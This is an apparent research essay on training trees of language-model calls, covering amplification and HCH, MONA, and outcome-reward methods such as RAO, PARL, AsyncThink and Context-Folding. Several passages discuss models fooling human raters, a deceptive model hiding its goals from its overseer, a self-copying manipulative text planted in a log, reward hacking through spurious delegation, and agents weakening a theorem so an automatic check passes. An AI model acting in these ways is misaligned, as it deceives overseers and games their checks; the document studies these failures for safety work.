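A recent method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) limits the search in another way. As David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained in an interview (Filan, 2025), it trains a model to choose each action according to a human's sense of whether that action is generally good. The human can think far ahead, but the model gets no reward for what happens later. The method aims to prevent forms of cheating that take several steps, though a single action could still fool the human.

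### P4: from good steps to a good whole

Christiano supports P4 with an analogy. If every step a system takes maximises some quantity X, then its behaviour as a whole maximises X. Similarly, he argues, steps that Hugh rates highly should lead to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, provided he is coherent. But people are often incoherent, and in a tree each person sees only a small part of the decision. Critics of HCH point out that human society also consists of people, yet frequently does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

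Suppose each person in the tree receives a symbol and a table of rules, such as "if you read 1 in state 7, write 0 and pass on state 12". Each step is harmless clerical work, but together the people are running a computer program, which might search for a message that manipulates whoever reads the final answer. None of them would have chosen to run such a program, but they can't tell that they are running it.

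In reply, Hubinger proposes instructing people not to run arbitrary programs. He thinks a tree of carefully instructed people is more likely to be too weak to compete than to be dangerous. A critic pointed out that a tree of people who answered only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly safe, so a claim that HCH is safe means little without a claim about what it can do. Hubinger called this a good point.

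Harm can also spread from one person to the next. If an attacker planted a self-copying text in the payment service's log, like the one in cousin_it's objection to HCH, one Hugh after another would pass it up to the top. In the tree of 1.1 billion people, if each person had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting such a chain, about 1,100 chains would start.

One defence is to show each person so little text that a harmful message wouldn't fit. But people who see so little can't understand the task, and it isn't clear how they could do complex work except by following rules blindly, as in the program example. Hubinger doubts that such a restricted tree could do much and thinks people need to see more. If they do, the tree needs some other protection against persuasive messages.

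### P5: from the target to the trained model

A perfectly safe tree could still train an unsafe model, because a model that behaves well in training may pursue different aims elsewhere. Christiano compared a system that wins approval in tests with humans, who don't reliably maximise their reproduction even though evolution selected them for it. He added that training a system to pursue a chosen goal has the same problem.

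The dispute about imitation is whether a model could become a dangerous planner by learning to predict people. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a critic who had written another post, "Imitation learning considered unsafe?", argued that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learned how limited human planning is, and could be dangerous in the meantime. The reply was that the people in the training data never try to take over the world, so a predictor that weighed every hypothesis against the data would immediately reject the idea that these people are superhuman planners. The critic called this a very good argument, but suspected that neural networks don't learn in such an orderly way.

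In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined arguments from six sources that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explained why they think those arguments are mistaken. Their case covers supervised learning from humans, so it doesn't apply to a model that learns to maximise ratings.

In addition to imitation, Hubinger wants Amp(M) to inspect M for deception during training. Amp(M) is always at least as strong as the system that M is learning to copy, but M may become stronger than that system if it finds a more compact way to do the same work. A deceptive model might also evade a stronger overseer. One commenter described a worse case, in which a new model realises that its goals differ from the humans' and decides to hide this. The previous model, while helping the humans examine the new one, might realise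 the same about itself and also decide to hide it.

Checking for myopia instead might avoid this, since a myopic model should never conclude that deception is worthwhile. Hubinger admitted that nobody yet knew how easy such a check would be.

He thinks P5 may be weaker under approval training, because it directly rewards M for fooling the human. M could learn to hide facts, or its inner workings could become harder to read. But approval training also rewards M for giving helpful information, which could make Amp(M) a better overseer.

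### The dispute over imitation and approval

Hubinger calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that does perfectly on it is at least trying to do what people want. He prefers imitation because he knows what its ideal end point is: HCH, which people can reason about because its parts are human. Approval training leads to a tree that also contains models, and he expects those models to game approval because people do so all the time.

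One critic argued that no objective could meet this definition, because for any perfect model there is another model that first hacks the computer it runs on and then gives the same answers. Hubinger replied that a model's output should include every effect it has on the outside world, which rules out the second model.

He also doubted that rating M only on how close its answer is to the human's own would make approval safe. The human still sees M's answer, which could change how they think about the rating.

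Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up questions, moved from imitation towards approval. According to the emails, Christiano's reason was the capacity problem. He had already written in *Humans Consulting HCH* that a version trained to maximise a human's evaluation could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, whereas a version based on prediction probably couldn't. He called this an intuition and said he didn't know.

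Saunders took a middle position. He thought that approval could be made safe, though he had not yet given the others a full argument for this, and he wanted to use imitation wherever it would work. He also saw a use for approval in research because it made experiments with people easier to run.

Failures of imitation are easier to notice than failures of reinforcement learning. If a robot trained by imitation always drops the blocks, its developers know that they need something better. Reinforcement learning can produce an answer that fools the overseer, and that failure looks like a success. This is a strong reason to prefer imitation where it works, but it won't persuade someone who expects less cautious developers to build more capable systems first.

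Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more general objection, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. He couldn't see any concrete design in which the whole scheme worked at once, and he thought that Christiano's answers to individual difficulties made other difficulties worse. The premises do conflict in places. Christiano accepted that a more guarded human is more likely to produce a tree that reflects human interests, but also a less capable one, which makes it harder for the overseer to keep ahead. A more capable overseer is in turn harder for M to copy.

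### What another training method would have to show

Developers who train a tree in some other way can't borrow the conclusion of this argument. They would need separate evidence for each premise:

- For P1, people with a node's task and the same help would have to produce its output themselves, or accept it once they understood it. This includes the requests that a node writes to its children.
- For P2, whatever scores the model has to tell good outputs from bad ones at the model's current level, even after long training towards a high score. If the scorer is a program, developers also need to know which parts of a run it can judge.
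- For P3, developers have to show that training doesn't select for results, or else that people understood what it selects for and accepted the kinds of method it might find.
- For P4, they have to test whole trees. The tests should include cases where one node sends a harmful message, and cases where many harmless-looking nodes carry out a harmful plan together.
- For P5, they need evidence from situations unlike the training tasks, and preferably evidence of how the model arrives at its outputs, because a model with other aims could behave perfectly throughout training.

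## How outcome reinforcement learning trains a tree of calls

When a model works through the payment log in one run, an outcome reward strengthens or weakens that whole run. If a root cuts the log into 100 pieces and calls a copy of the model on each, a single reward has to cover 101 runs, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which of them went wrong. Credit assignment means deciding which calls to strengthen and which to weaken. The methods developers have used to train trees of calls since late 2025 differ mainly in how they assign credit.

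### One policy at every node

Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), which Gandhi and colleagues published in May 2026, trains a model on every call in the tree. The same model handles all of these calls, so it has to learn both to do a task and to write tasks for copies of itself.

Each node works in a Python session, as in Zhang and colleagues' system. A child can return any Python object, such as a list of events with their times. The parent can start many children at once, or wait for one result before writing the next task. Gandhi and colleagues limit the depth of the tree and the number of steps a node may take.

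For each training task, the model produces eight separate trees. Every node then receives a reward:

R(node) = s(node) + λ × (average of s over the node's children)

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a node did the task it received. A program can compute the score if the subtask has a checkable answer, and another language model can assign it if not. If neither is available, the root's success can be used instead. The second term is a bonus for setting tasks that the children complete, and a node without children doesn't get it. Because the bonus depends on the children's average score, a parent can't increase it just by starting more children.

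λ sets the size of the bonus. Gandhi and colleagues used 0.4 in one of their three main tests, to encourage delegation early in training, and 0 in the other two. When λ is 0, good delegation benefits a parent only by making it more likely to complete its own task. A positive λ also rewards the parent for setting tasks that its children can easily complete, even if those tasks don't help with its own.

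### Credit inside the tree

Suppose the root sends one child a query for unusual events between midnight and 3 a.m. and another child a query for those between 3 and 6 a.m. Both children answer correctly, but the root's final answer wrongly gives the database as the cause, so the tree fails. Suppose also that the roots of the other trees for this task received an average reward of 0.5, which serves as the baseline.

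If every node receives the root's reward, all three get an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and training makes the children's good work less likely. With node rewards and λ = 0.4, the root earns 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so its advantage is −0.1. Each child's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training makes their good work more likely. The root's −0.1 still applies to everything it wrote, including its two sensible requests, because node rewards don't distinguish the good and bad parts of a single call.

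The opposite mistake occurs in successful trees. Suppose the first child finds the 01:12 line, the second returns an invented list of events, and the root answers correctly without using the list. If every node shares the root's reward, all three get +0.5, and training reinforces the invented list. With node rewards, the root earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 and gets +0.7, the first child gets +0.5, and the second gets −0.5.

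Node rewards credit a child for a correct answer even when the question was unnecessary. If the root had told the second child to count the lines that mention printers, and the child had done so correctly, the child would have received +0.5 and the root's advantage would have risen from +0.7 to +0.9.

Sharing the root's reward can also work, because such errors tend to cancel over many trees, but the model needs more trees to learn the same thing.

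### The baseline and the depth weights

RAO calculates each node's advantage as

A(node) = R(node) − b

where b is the average reward of the roots in the other seven trees for the same task. It would be more precise to compare a child with other attempts at the same subtask, but the model invents its subtasks, and two trees rarely contain the same one. Using the roots' average for every node also saves training a second model to predict rewards.

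This arrangement helps most while a task is still too hard. With a plain outcome reward, the model learns nothing when all eight roots fail. In RAO with λ = 0, the baseline is then 0, so a child that completed its own task gets +1. The model can therefore learn to read 200 lines of the log before it can answer any question about the whole file. Gandhi and colleagues call this a curriculum that the model generates for itself. Iterated amplification was also meant to progress from small questions to large ones, but a human chose the small questions.

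On an easy task, subtracting the baseline can penalize even a perfect answer. With λ = 0.4, a root that succeeds along with all its children earns 1.4. If the other seven roots all earn this, a child at the bottom of the tree gets 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer would get −1.4, so training pushes wrong answers down harder, and right answers still become more likely on average. Gandhi and colleagues prove that subtracting the baseline b changes how much single updates vary, but not their average direction. This is because b depends only on the other trees, which the model samples independently, and the average of ∇ log π over everything the model might write is zero.

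Trees also contain far more children than roots. A training batch has 16 tasks with eight trees each, which makes 128 roots. If every root calls ten children, the batch also has 1,280 children, and the update mostly reflects their work. To prevent this, RAO gives each node at depth d the weight

w = N / ((D + 1) × N_d)

where N is the number of nodes in the batch, N_d is the number at depth d, and D is the greatest depth, counting the root as 0. In this batch, each root has a weight of 1,408 / (2 × 128) = 5.5 and each child has 0.55. The two levels then have equal total weight, and one root counts as much as ten children.

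### What the trained trees achieve

Gandhi and colleagues compared models trained with RAO with models that they trained by reinforcement learning to work alone.

| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent | Speed on tasks that both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20% | 88% | Recursive agent 2.5 times faster |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 | 0.320 | Recursive agent 14 times slower |
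| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | Recursive agent 18 times slower |

TextCraft-Synth is a game in which the model must craft an item from ingredients, some of which it must craft first. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medium tasks, whose recipes have four to six levels, and tested it on hard ones with seven to nine. The single agent's context window was large enough for every task, so context length doesn't explain the gap in the table. When the researchers cut the window to 8,000 tokens, the single agent solved no hard tasks, while the recursive agent still solved 88 per cent.

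Extra attempts didn't close the gap either. The single agent solved 48 per cent of the hard tasks when it had 25 tries at each and needed only one success, and it used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent.

This is strong evidence that the model learned to delegate well, but weaker evidence that it learned to decompose a problem. A recipe already lists the parts of the task, and the recursive agent is told that delegating the intermediate ingredients is "highly recommended".

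Oolong-Real asks questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on it with a context window of 32,000 tokens, although every transcript has at least 55,000. The single agent couldn't read a whole transcript in training, so it learned to search for words and patterns. It still relied on these searches in the test, where its window was eight times as large. Part of the gap between the single and recursive agents therefore comes from the limit on training. The recursive agent learned to cut the transcript into chunks and have children read them, though for a while mid-training it printed the whole transcript into the root's context and ran out of room.

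DeepDive questions require a chain of web searches, each dependent on the last. The recursive agent answered 20 of 50 test questions and the single agent 12, but with so few questions, much of that difference could be due to chance. On questions that both answered, the recursive agent used about 561,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for the single agent. Only 1.6 per cent of its calls to children ran in parallel. In TextCraft-Synth, where 84 per cent of these calls ran in parallel, the recursive agent was faster on hard tasks and used a seventh as many tokens as the single agent, because a single agent has to reprocess its growing history at every step.

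The trees took different shapes in the three tests. In TextCraft-Synth, deeper recipes led to deeper trees, and on hard tasks the model went beyond the six levels allowed in training. In Oolong-Real, nearly all successful trees had a single layer of children. In DeepDive, the recursive agent's trees had an average maximum depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents answered and 4 on questions that only the recursive agent answered.

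The recursive agent's advantage disappears on easy tasks. In another test, which involved finding one relevant message in a user's emails, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up. All the tests also favour recursion because their subtasks are mostly smaller versions of the main task. Fixing a large program, by contrast, might require child agents to do quite different jobs, such as finding a fault, writing a repair and testing it.

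To find out which parts of RAO mattered, the researchers trained four versions on medium TextCraft-Synth tasks for 100 steps each:

| | Equal weight for each depth | No depth weights |
|---|---|---|
| Node rewards | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Root reward given to every node | 0.79 | 0.61 |

With depth weights, node rewards raised the success rate from 0.79 to 0.89. The weights made a bigger difference, adding 14 percentage points with node rewards and 18 without. The task was ideal for node rewards because a program could check whether each child had crafted the right item. But the model reached 0.79 without any score for its subtasks, so a developer who can check only final results can still train a tree this way.

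In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran RAO as a baseline for their own method, SERA, in which the model learns to score its own subtasks. They used the same four-billion-parameter model and added a harder level to TextCraft-Synth. RAO averaged 69 per cent across all levels, compared with 29 and 33 per cent for two versions of a trained single agent. On TextWorld-Sync, a game about coordinating several agents, RAO averaged 52 per cent and the single agents averaged about 39 per cent.

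The re-run supports the main finding, but it exaggerates the gap on hard crafting tasks, where RAO solved 70 per cent and the single agents none. Lyu and colleagues allowed each agent at most 20 steps, so a tree gets 20 steps for every node while a single agent gets only 20 in total. The hard tasks that the single agent solved in the original study took it about 250 steps, so a single agent limited to 20 has practically no chance.

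### Training only the root

A developer can also avoid the credit problem by training only the root. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters released in early 2026. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The root, called the orchestrator, learns to assign tasks to the children, which are earlier versions of the model with fixed parameters. PARL treats a child's reply as outside information, much like a page from a web search.

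The Kimi team gives two reasons for this design. Some children may work badly even when the final answer is correct, or well when it is wrong, so it is hard to know what the children should learn from the outcome. The team also expected training to be less stable if the root and the children changed together. In the two log examples, PARL would give the root −0.5 and +0.5 and leave the children unchanged. A child that fabricated events would keep doing so, and the root could only learn to change its requests or rely less on the replies.

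The full reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The reward has three parts. The first rewards the root for starting children, because without it the root tends to do everything itself, which the team calls serial collapse. The second rewards the root when the children finish their tasks, which discourages it from starting children that have nothing useful to do. The third scores the final result. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts.

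The team also limits a run by its critical steps, which count only the slowest child in each group. If the root takes one step to start three children that need 8, 12 and 30 steps, the run uses 31 critical steps, although the four calls take 51 steps in total. Splitting the longest task into two halves of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding another short task doesn't change the count. The training tasks are too long to finish one step after another within the limit, which gives the root an incentive to work in parallel even though its instructions don't mention doing so.

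According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the resulting swarm can run up to 100 children and make up to 1,500 tool calls. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4. The same model working alone scored 60.6, or 74.9 when it could clear its history each time its context filled up. Most of the swarm's apparent gain therefore comes from avoiding a full context, and it scores 3.5 points higher than the simpler method of clearing the history.

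The swarm also beat the single agent 79.0 to 72.7 on WideSearch, which requires gathering many separate facts. The single agent had no way to manage its context there, and Kimi counted any task that ran out of context as failed. The swarm's advantage in speed is clearer, since it reached the same quality on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast. None of these scores compares a trained root with an untrained one that could call the same children, so they don't measure PARL's own contribution.

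### One result for every node

A simpler option, between RAO and PARL, is to train every node on the result of the whole tree. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Era of Agentic Organization* with a method called AsyncThink. One model acts as both an organizer and its workers. The organizer can give a worker a question, keep thinking while the worker is busy, and collect the answer when it needs it. Workers can't call workers of their own.

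Chi and colleagues reward the model mainly for a correct final answer. They add a smaller reward for keeping several workers busy at once, capped so that the model can't collect it indefinitely. They compare each attempt's total reward with those of other attempts at the same problem and assign the resulting advantage to every token that the organizer and the workers wrote. They exclude the copies of the workers' answers in the organizer's context, since the organizer didn't write them.

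On a number puzzle in which the model has to reach a target in four different ways, the method found all four in 89.0 per cent of cases, compared with 68.6 per cent for a model trained to think in a single sequence and 70.5 per cent for two such attempts combined. On two mathematics competitions, the method scored about the same as four combined attempts (73.3 against 72.8 per cent on one and 38.7 per cent for both on the other) but took 28 per cent less time. The model trained on number puzzles also solved 89.4 per cent of small Sudoku grids, which it had never seen in training, five points more than the combined attempts.

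*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same shared result and adds penalties. Its model can leave the main thread to work on a subtask in a branch. When the model returns, the program removes the branch's steps from its context and keeps only a short report. A branch begins with everything in the main thread so far, so it isn't quite a fresh call. As in AsyncThink, the tree has only one level below the root.

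Every token in the main thread and its branches shares a final reward of 1 or 0. Sun and colleagues found that this wasn't enough to teach good delegation, so they added penalties. When the main thread fills more than half of its allowed context, they subtract 1 from its tokens, except those that open a branch. They subtract 0.2 from every token in a branch if GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, classifies the branch as off-task. They also subtract 1 for a failed tool call.

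The adjusted reward cannot fall below 0, so the penalties have no effect in failed runs. In a successful run, a branch that strayed still earns 0.8. If half the runs succeed, the average reward is 0.5, so training still reinforces that branch, but less than it would without the penalty. The penalty for an overlong main thread is much harsher, because the tokens there are rewarded as if the run had failed.

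The team trained a 36-billion-parameter model and tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Before training, the model could already use branches and answered 42.0 per cent correctly. Training on the final result alone raised this to 56.7 per cent, and adding the penalties raised it to 62.0 per cent. A single agent with the same training and a context ten times as long answered 54.0 per cent correctly, only four questions fewer than the branching model trained on the result alone.

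Training on the result alone also lengthened the main thread from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000, and the share of runs that finished within the context limit fell from 81 to 74 per cent. Although the model got better at answering questions, it got worse at the delegation its developers wanted. With the penalties, the main thread shrank to about 8,000 tokens, and 94 per cent of runs finished.

A report from a branch is both something the model writes and part of what it sees next. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that methods of this kind overlook the difference between these roles. When training changes how a model writes summaries, it also changes the situations in which the model later acts, and standard reinforcement learning assumes that these stay stable. *FoldAct* therefore calculates separate training signals for summaries and for other actions.

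The table below applies the four main methods to the two log examples, with a baseline of 0.5. It leaves out the bonuses for parallel work and finished subtasks in PARL and AsyncThink, and any rescaling of the advantages.

| Method | Nodes that learn | Root fails, both children succeed | Root succeeds, one child succeeds and one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO, λ = 0.4 | All | Root −0.1, children +0.5 | Root +0.7, good child +0.5, bad child −0.5 |
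| PARL | Root | Root −0.5 | Root +0.5 |
| AsyncThink | All | All −0.5 | All +0.5 |
| Context-Folding | All | All −0.5 | All +0.5, or +0.3 for a child that strayed |

Only RAO discourages the invented list of events in the last column. Context-Folding reduces a child's reward for working outside its assigned task, but not for doing that task badly.

### Why developers train on outcomes

The simplest alternative to training is to let a model delegate and tell it to do so. Lyu and colleagues tried this with the untrained four-billion-parameter model. Its average rose by 3.3 points on TextCraft-Synth, to 26 per cent, and by 3.8 points on TextWorld-Sync, to 17 per cent. On easy crafting tasks it did slightly worse than when it worked alone. RAO raised the same model's averages to 69 and 52 per cent. A model of this size therefore gains little from being able to call copies of itself until it has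 learned how to use them, though larger models may delegate better without training.

These figures compare reinforcement learning with instructions, not with imitation. Imitation requires examples, but Chi and colleagues note that existing text rarely shows an organizer and its workers thinking together, so they had GPT-4o write some. When more than one worker was available, the organizer in these examples nearly always either used one worker at a time or started all the workers before collecting their answers. To get more variety, the researchers chose sequences of actions at random and told GPT-4o to follow them.

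They then measured what each stage of training contributed:

| Training | Number puzzle | Mathematics (AMC-23) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 64.8% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.0% | 73.3% |

The first row makes imitation look worse than it is, because the imitation stage was meant to teach only the format for calling workers, and the researchers screened GPT-4o's examples for format errors. They kept this stage because, as the second row shows, the model trained without the examples learned to call workers but never ran more than one at a time. Imitating the examples gave the model more patterns for the reward to strengthen.

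With better examples, imitation can outperform outcome training, as it did in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. But there Claude Opus 5.5 first had to find the programs behind the examples. With outcome training, a developer needs only tasks with checkable answers, and the model can then find ways of delegating that nobody has written down. This is a considerable practical advantage for tasks that are hard to divide up but easy to check, such as finding the cause of the payment failure.

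Wei Dai asked whether developers rely on reinforcement learning because language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, reason too poorly for amplification to keep making them more capable. He wondered whether such a weakness would come from language models, human reasoning or reasoning itself. If it came from human reasoning, HCH would never have worked.

One participant in the discussion thought that language models had a fixable weakness but that HCH had a deeper one, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Testing something is also often much easier than working it out. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until reasoning can't recover the answer. In the log case, the Hughs might agree that the skipped cleanup job was the likely cause, but rerunning the night with the job switched on would show whether they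 were right. An outcome reward brings the results of such tests into training. The objection is less serious if the people in the tree can also run tests, which the idea of amplification does not forbid.

The same participant pointed out that much of the progress from reinforcement learning comes from letting a model think about a problem for a long time and then training it to reach the answer faster. Amplification works similarly, with a tree of helpers providing the extra thought. Another participant agreed, but added that a model searching a very large space needs a good sense of which paths are promising. In the second participant's view, math and programming problems with checkable answers can teach that sense up to roughly human level and somewhat beyond before the method reaches its limits.

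A third participant doubted that trees think as well as individuals. A person who works on a question for longer keeps intuitions that they never write down, whereas the nodes of a tree exchange only text. This criticism applies to RAO as much as to HCH, though training might teach a model to write messages that lose less information.

None of the participants offered experiments, and none of the four projects tried amplification as a comparison, so their results don't show that amplification had reached its limit. The results fit equally well with the more ordinary explanation that developers have plenty of tasks with checkable answers but very few records of people delegating well, and reinforcement learning needs only the tasks.

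## How learned delegation departs from human decomposition

A root trained on outcomes may divide the payment log in a way that no engineer would choose, and that division may still be sound. The root may also use a familiar method only because it earns a bonus. Drift, the movement of a trained system away from decompositions that a human would produce or endorse, therefore needs a more precise definition.

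### Three senses of drift

Take a question q and a split d, meaning a way of dividing q together with the requests that go to the children. Let h(d | q) be the share of competent people who would choose d if they had the same tools and helpers, and π(d | q) the probability that the model chooses it. Drift can then mean any of the following:

- Unusual splits: the model chooses splits more or less often than people do. One measure is half the sum of |π(d | q) − h(d | q)| over all splits, which is 0 when the frequencies match and 1 when they don't overlap at all.
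- Unendorsed splits: the model chooses splits that a person would reject even with enough time and explanation to understand them. The measure is the share of the model's splits that a person would reject.
- Reward-serving splits: the model prefers d to an alternative because d earns more reward in training, although d is no more likely to get the user's task done.

In the invented figures for the log, people use chunks 78 per cent of the time, keywords 20 per cent and shorthand 2 per cent. A model that always uses the shorthand scores 0.98 for unusual splits. If the engineer rejects codes that are hard to read, all its splits are also unendorsed. But they aren't reward-serving, because the shorthand finds the cause in 90 per cent of runs. By contrast, if a root has two children read every chunk only because each child earns it a bonus, the split is reward-serving, though it might look like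 ordinary double-checking.

A split can also be unusual without being either of the other two. Suppose most engineers would split the log by time, but the model gives each child all of one program's lines for the night. The cleanup job's skipped run then stands out against the job's regular runs, and the model finds the cause more often. An engineer who had never thought of this split would probably accept it at once.

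*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project to formalize a theorem from quantum physics in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. An orchestrator assigned parts of the work to a team of language-model agents. The agents proved a special case through the Skolem–Noether theorem, a classical result in algebra, which isn't the standard route in the literature. They could use it directly because Lean's library already covered the algebra they needed. The physicists welcomed this as a sign that such systems can connect distant fields.

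The same agents also added an assumption that made the main theorem easier to prove but meant it applied to far fewer cases. Lean accepted the correct proof, and people found the problem only when they reviewed what the agents had set out to prove. Lu and colleagues weren't studying the effects of training, so the project doesn't show how reward changes delegation. It does show that an automatic check can pass both a good unusual method and a result that doesn't serve its purpose.

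### How far reward can move an imitated policy

Suppose a model has learned to imitate people's plans for the log, and a developer now trains it on outcomes. To keep it near its starting point, the developer can subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original ones. Write π₀(p) for the starting probability of plan p, π(p) for the new one and s(p) for the plan's success rate. Training then maximises

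Σ π(p) s(p) − β Σ π(p) log(π(p) / π₀(p))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the model can raise one only by lowering another. At the maximum, no such exchange helps, so the derivative with respect to π(p) has the same value for every plan:

s(p) − β log(π(p) / π₀(p)) − β = constant

Solving for π(p) gives

π(p) = π₀(p) × exp(s(p) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each plan's new probability is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(success/β). For the three log plans, the results are as follows:

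| β | Chunks | Keywords | Shorthand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 78% | 20% | 2% | 58.6% |
| 0.3 | 79.8% | 14.7% | 5.6% | 60.2% |
| 0.1 | 62.1% | 5.9% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| 0.05 | 8.8% | 0.3% | 90.9% | 87.2% |

The shorthand rises from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent under the strong penalty and to about 91 per cent under the weak one. Chunks start out 39 times as likely as the shorthand, but the shorthand's lead of 0.3 in success multiplies its share relative to chunks by exp(0.3/β), so it overtakes them once β falls below about 0.08. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore produces a model that has mostly stopped using the human plan, which is a larger change than a developer might expect.

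The formula uses only a plan's starting probability and its success rate. If the split by program also started at 2 per cent and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the penalty would hold it back as much as the shorthand, although people would accept only one of them. The penalty also keeps the model close to its starting policy, which resembles human practice only if the model learned it from people.

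Without a penalty, the best plan's share approaches 100 per cent as training continues, as long as the model sometimes tries that plan. Suppose an idealised update multiplies each plan's probability by exp(ηs), where η is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t updates, each probability is proportional to π₀ × exp(ηts), the same result as a penalty with β = 1/(ηt). With η = 0.1, the model uses the shorthand about 6 per cent of the time after 33 updates and 91 per cent after 200. Real updates are noisier, but a short experiment can still make an unpenalised recipe look much safer than it is.

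The training objective Gandhi and colleagues give for RAO has no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Their experiments were also fairly short, with about 75 training steps in the DeepDive comparison and 50 or 100 in the comparisons between versions of the method.

### Delegation that follows the task

In those experiments, RAO mostly produced delegation that suited the task. The trained agent ran 83.9 per cent of its calls to children concurrently in TextCraft-Synth, where it could often make ingredients independently, but only 1.6 per cent in DeepDive, where each search depends on the last. The depth of its delegation trees also varied with the task.

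A sensible person would probably make the same choices, but the agent didn't have to discover all of them. The instructions for the crafting game recommend delegation and tell the agent to run independent tasks in parallel and hand over one group of related items at a time. A lookup function reports how many levels of crafting each item needs, and the instructions explain how to turn that number into a step budget for a child agent. So people had written much of the plan before training began. The concurrency figures also cover only the trained agents, so they don't show how much training changed concurrency.

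On Oolong-Real, the root printed whole transcripts from about step 40 to step 80 of training, then went back to dividing them. This happened possibly because the same model serves as root and child. Printing and reading everything works well for a child given a short chunk, and that behavior, once reinforced in the children, could carry over to the root. Someone who examined only the finished agent would have missed this phase, while a check at step 60 would have wrongly suggested that the agent was learning to stop dividing transcripts.

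### Paying for delegation

Delegation failed more seriously when the agent was rewarded directly for delegating. RAO's optional bonus depends on the success rate of a root's children. Gandhi and colleagues compared it with a bonus based on the number of successful children, using a weight λ of 0.4 for both. With the count bonus, the agent learned to launch many children on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of children and the time per training step grew out of control, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. Training with the rate bonus remained stable.

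A root's rewards under the two rules show why:

| What the root does | Reward with count bonus | Reward with rate bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves the task with two useful children | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Fails the task but starts ten trivial children | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Ten children who each correctly count the lines in an empty file earn the root a count bonus of 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, four times the reward for solving the task. Three such children would earn it 1.2, which is still more than the task reward. If the other roots in the group average 1.8, a root that spawns the ten children but fails the task has an advantage of +2.2, while a root that solves the task alone has −0.8. Training therefore makes spawning trivial children more likely and solving the task alone less likely. Under the rate rule, the ten children earn 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, the same as one trivial child.

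The count bonus may also have made it harder for the children to learn. RAO subtracts the average reward of the other roots from every child's reward as well. Once those roots average 5, a child with no children of its own gets 1 − 5 = −4 for a right answer and −5 for a wrong one. A right answer still earns 1 more, but the large negative shift in both rewards adds noise to the updates.

The rate bonus limits the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a root needs the answer to one hard question, which a child gets right half the time. Asking only that question earns an average bonus of 0.2. Adding nine trivial questions raises the children's average success rate to 95 per cent and the average bonus to 0.38. The bonus therefore rewards the root for adding easy questions it does not need, and a model that trained for longer might learn to add them.

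### Too little delegation and too much

The opposite failure is serial collapse, in which the root does everything itself. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as a local optimum, which means that small changes to the root's behaviour don't improve its score, and PARL had to counter it.

Training can make delegation rarer even when good delegation would beat working alone, because the root writes poor requests at first and the runs in which it delegates fail more often. As it delegates less, it gets less practice. If the root delegates in 10 per cent of runs and training samples eight runs per task, 43 per cent of these groups of eight contain no delegation. If it delegates in 1 per cent of runs, 92 per cent contain none.

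PARL's reward for starting children counters this, but a root can earn it by starting many children without meaningfully dividing the task. The Kimi developers call this spurious parallelism and treat it as reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what its developers want. Their reward for finished subtasks only partly fixes this, because a child can also finish a useless subtask, such as counting the lines in an empty file. The main protection is that the weights on both rewards fall to zero during training.

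By then, the root may have picked up habits that rewarding the result can't correct. In the formula above, two plans with the same success rate keep the same relative probabilities, however long training lasts. If a needless child neither helps nor harms the answer, rewarding the answer won't remove it. PARL's limit on critical steps, which counts only the slowest child in each group, won't remove it either if the needless child is quick. Removing the bonuses takes away the incentive for spurious parallelism, but to remove the habit as well, a developer has to penalize each call.

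### Program parts that shrink in training

When the task is to write a computer program, researchers can count the parts of a split task directly. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained models at Meta to split competitive programming problems into at most six functions. One copy of the model names each function and describes what it should do. Another copy then writes eight versions of each function without seeing the code for the others. With six functions, these 48 short pieces of code can be combined into 8⁶, or 262,144, possible programs. During training, the researchers tested up to 512 combinations per split, and a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the hidden tests.

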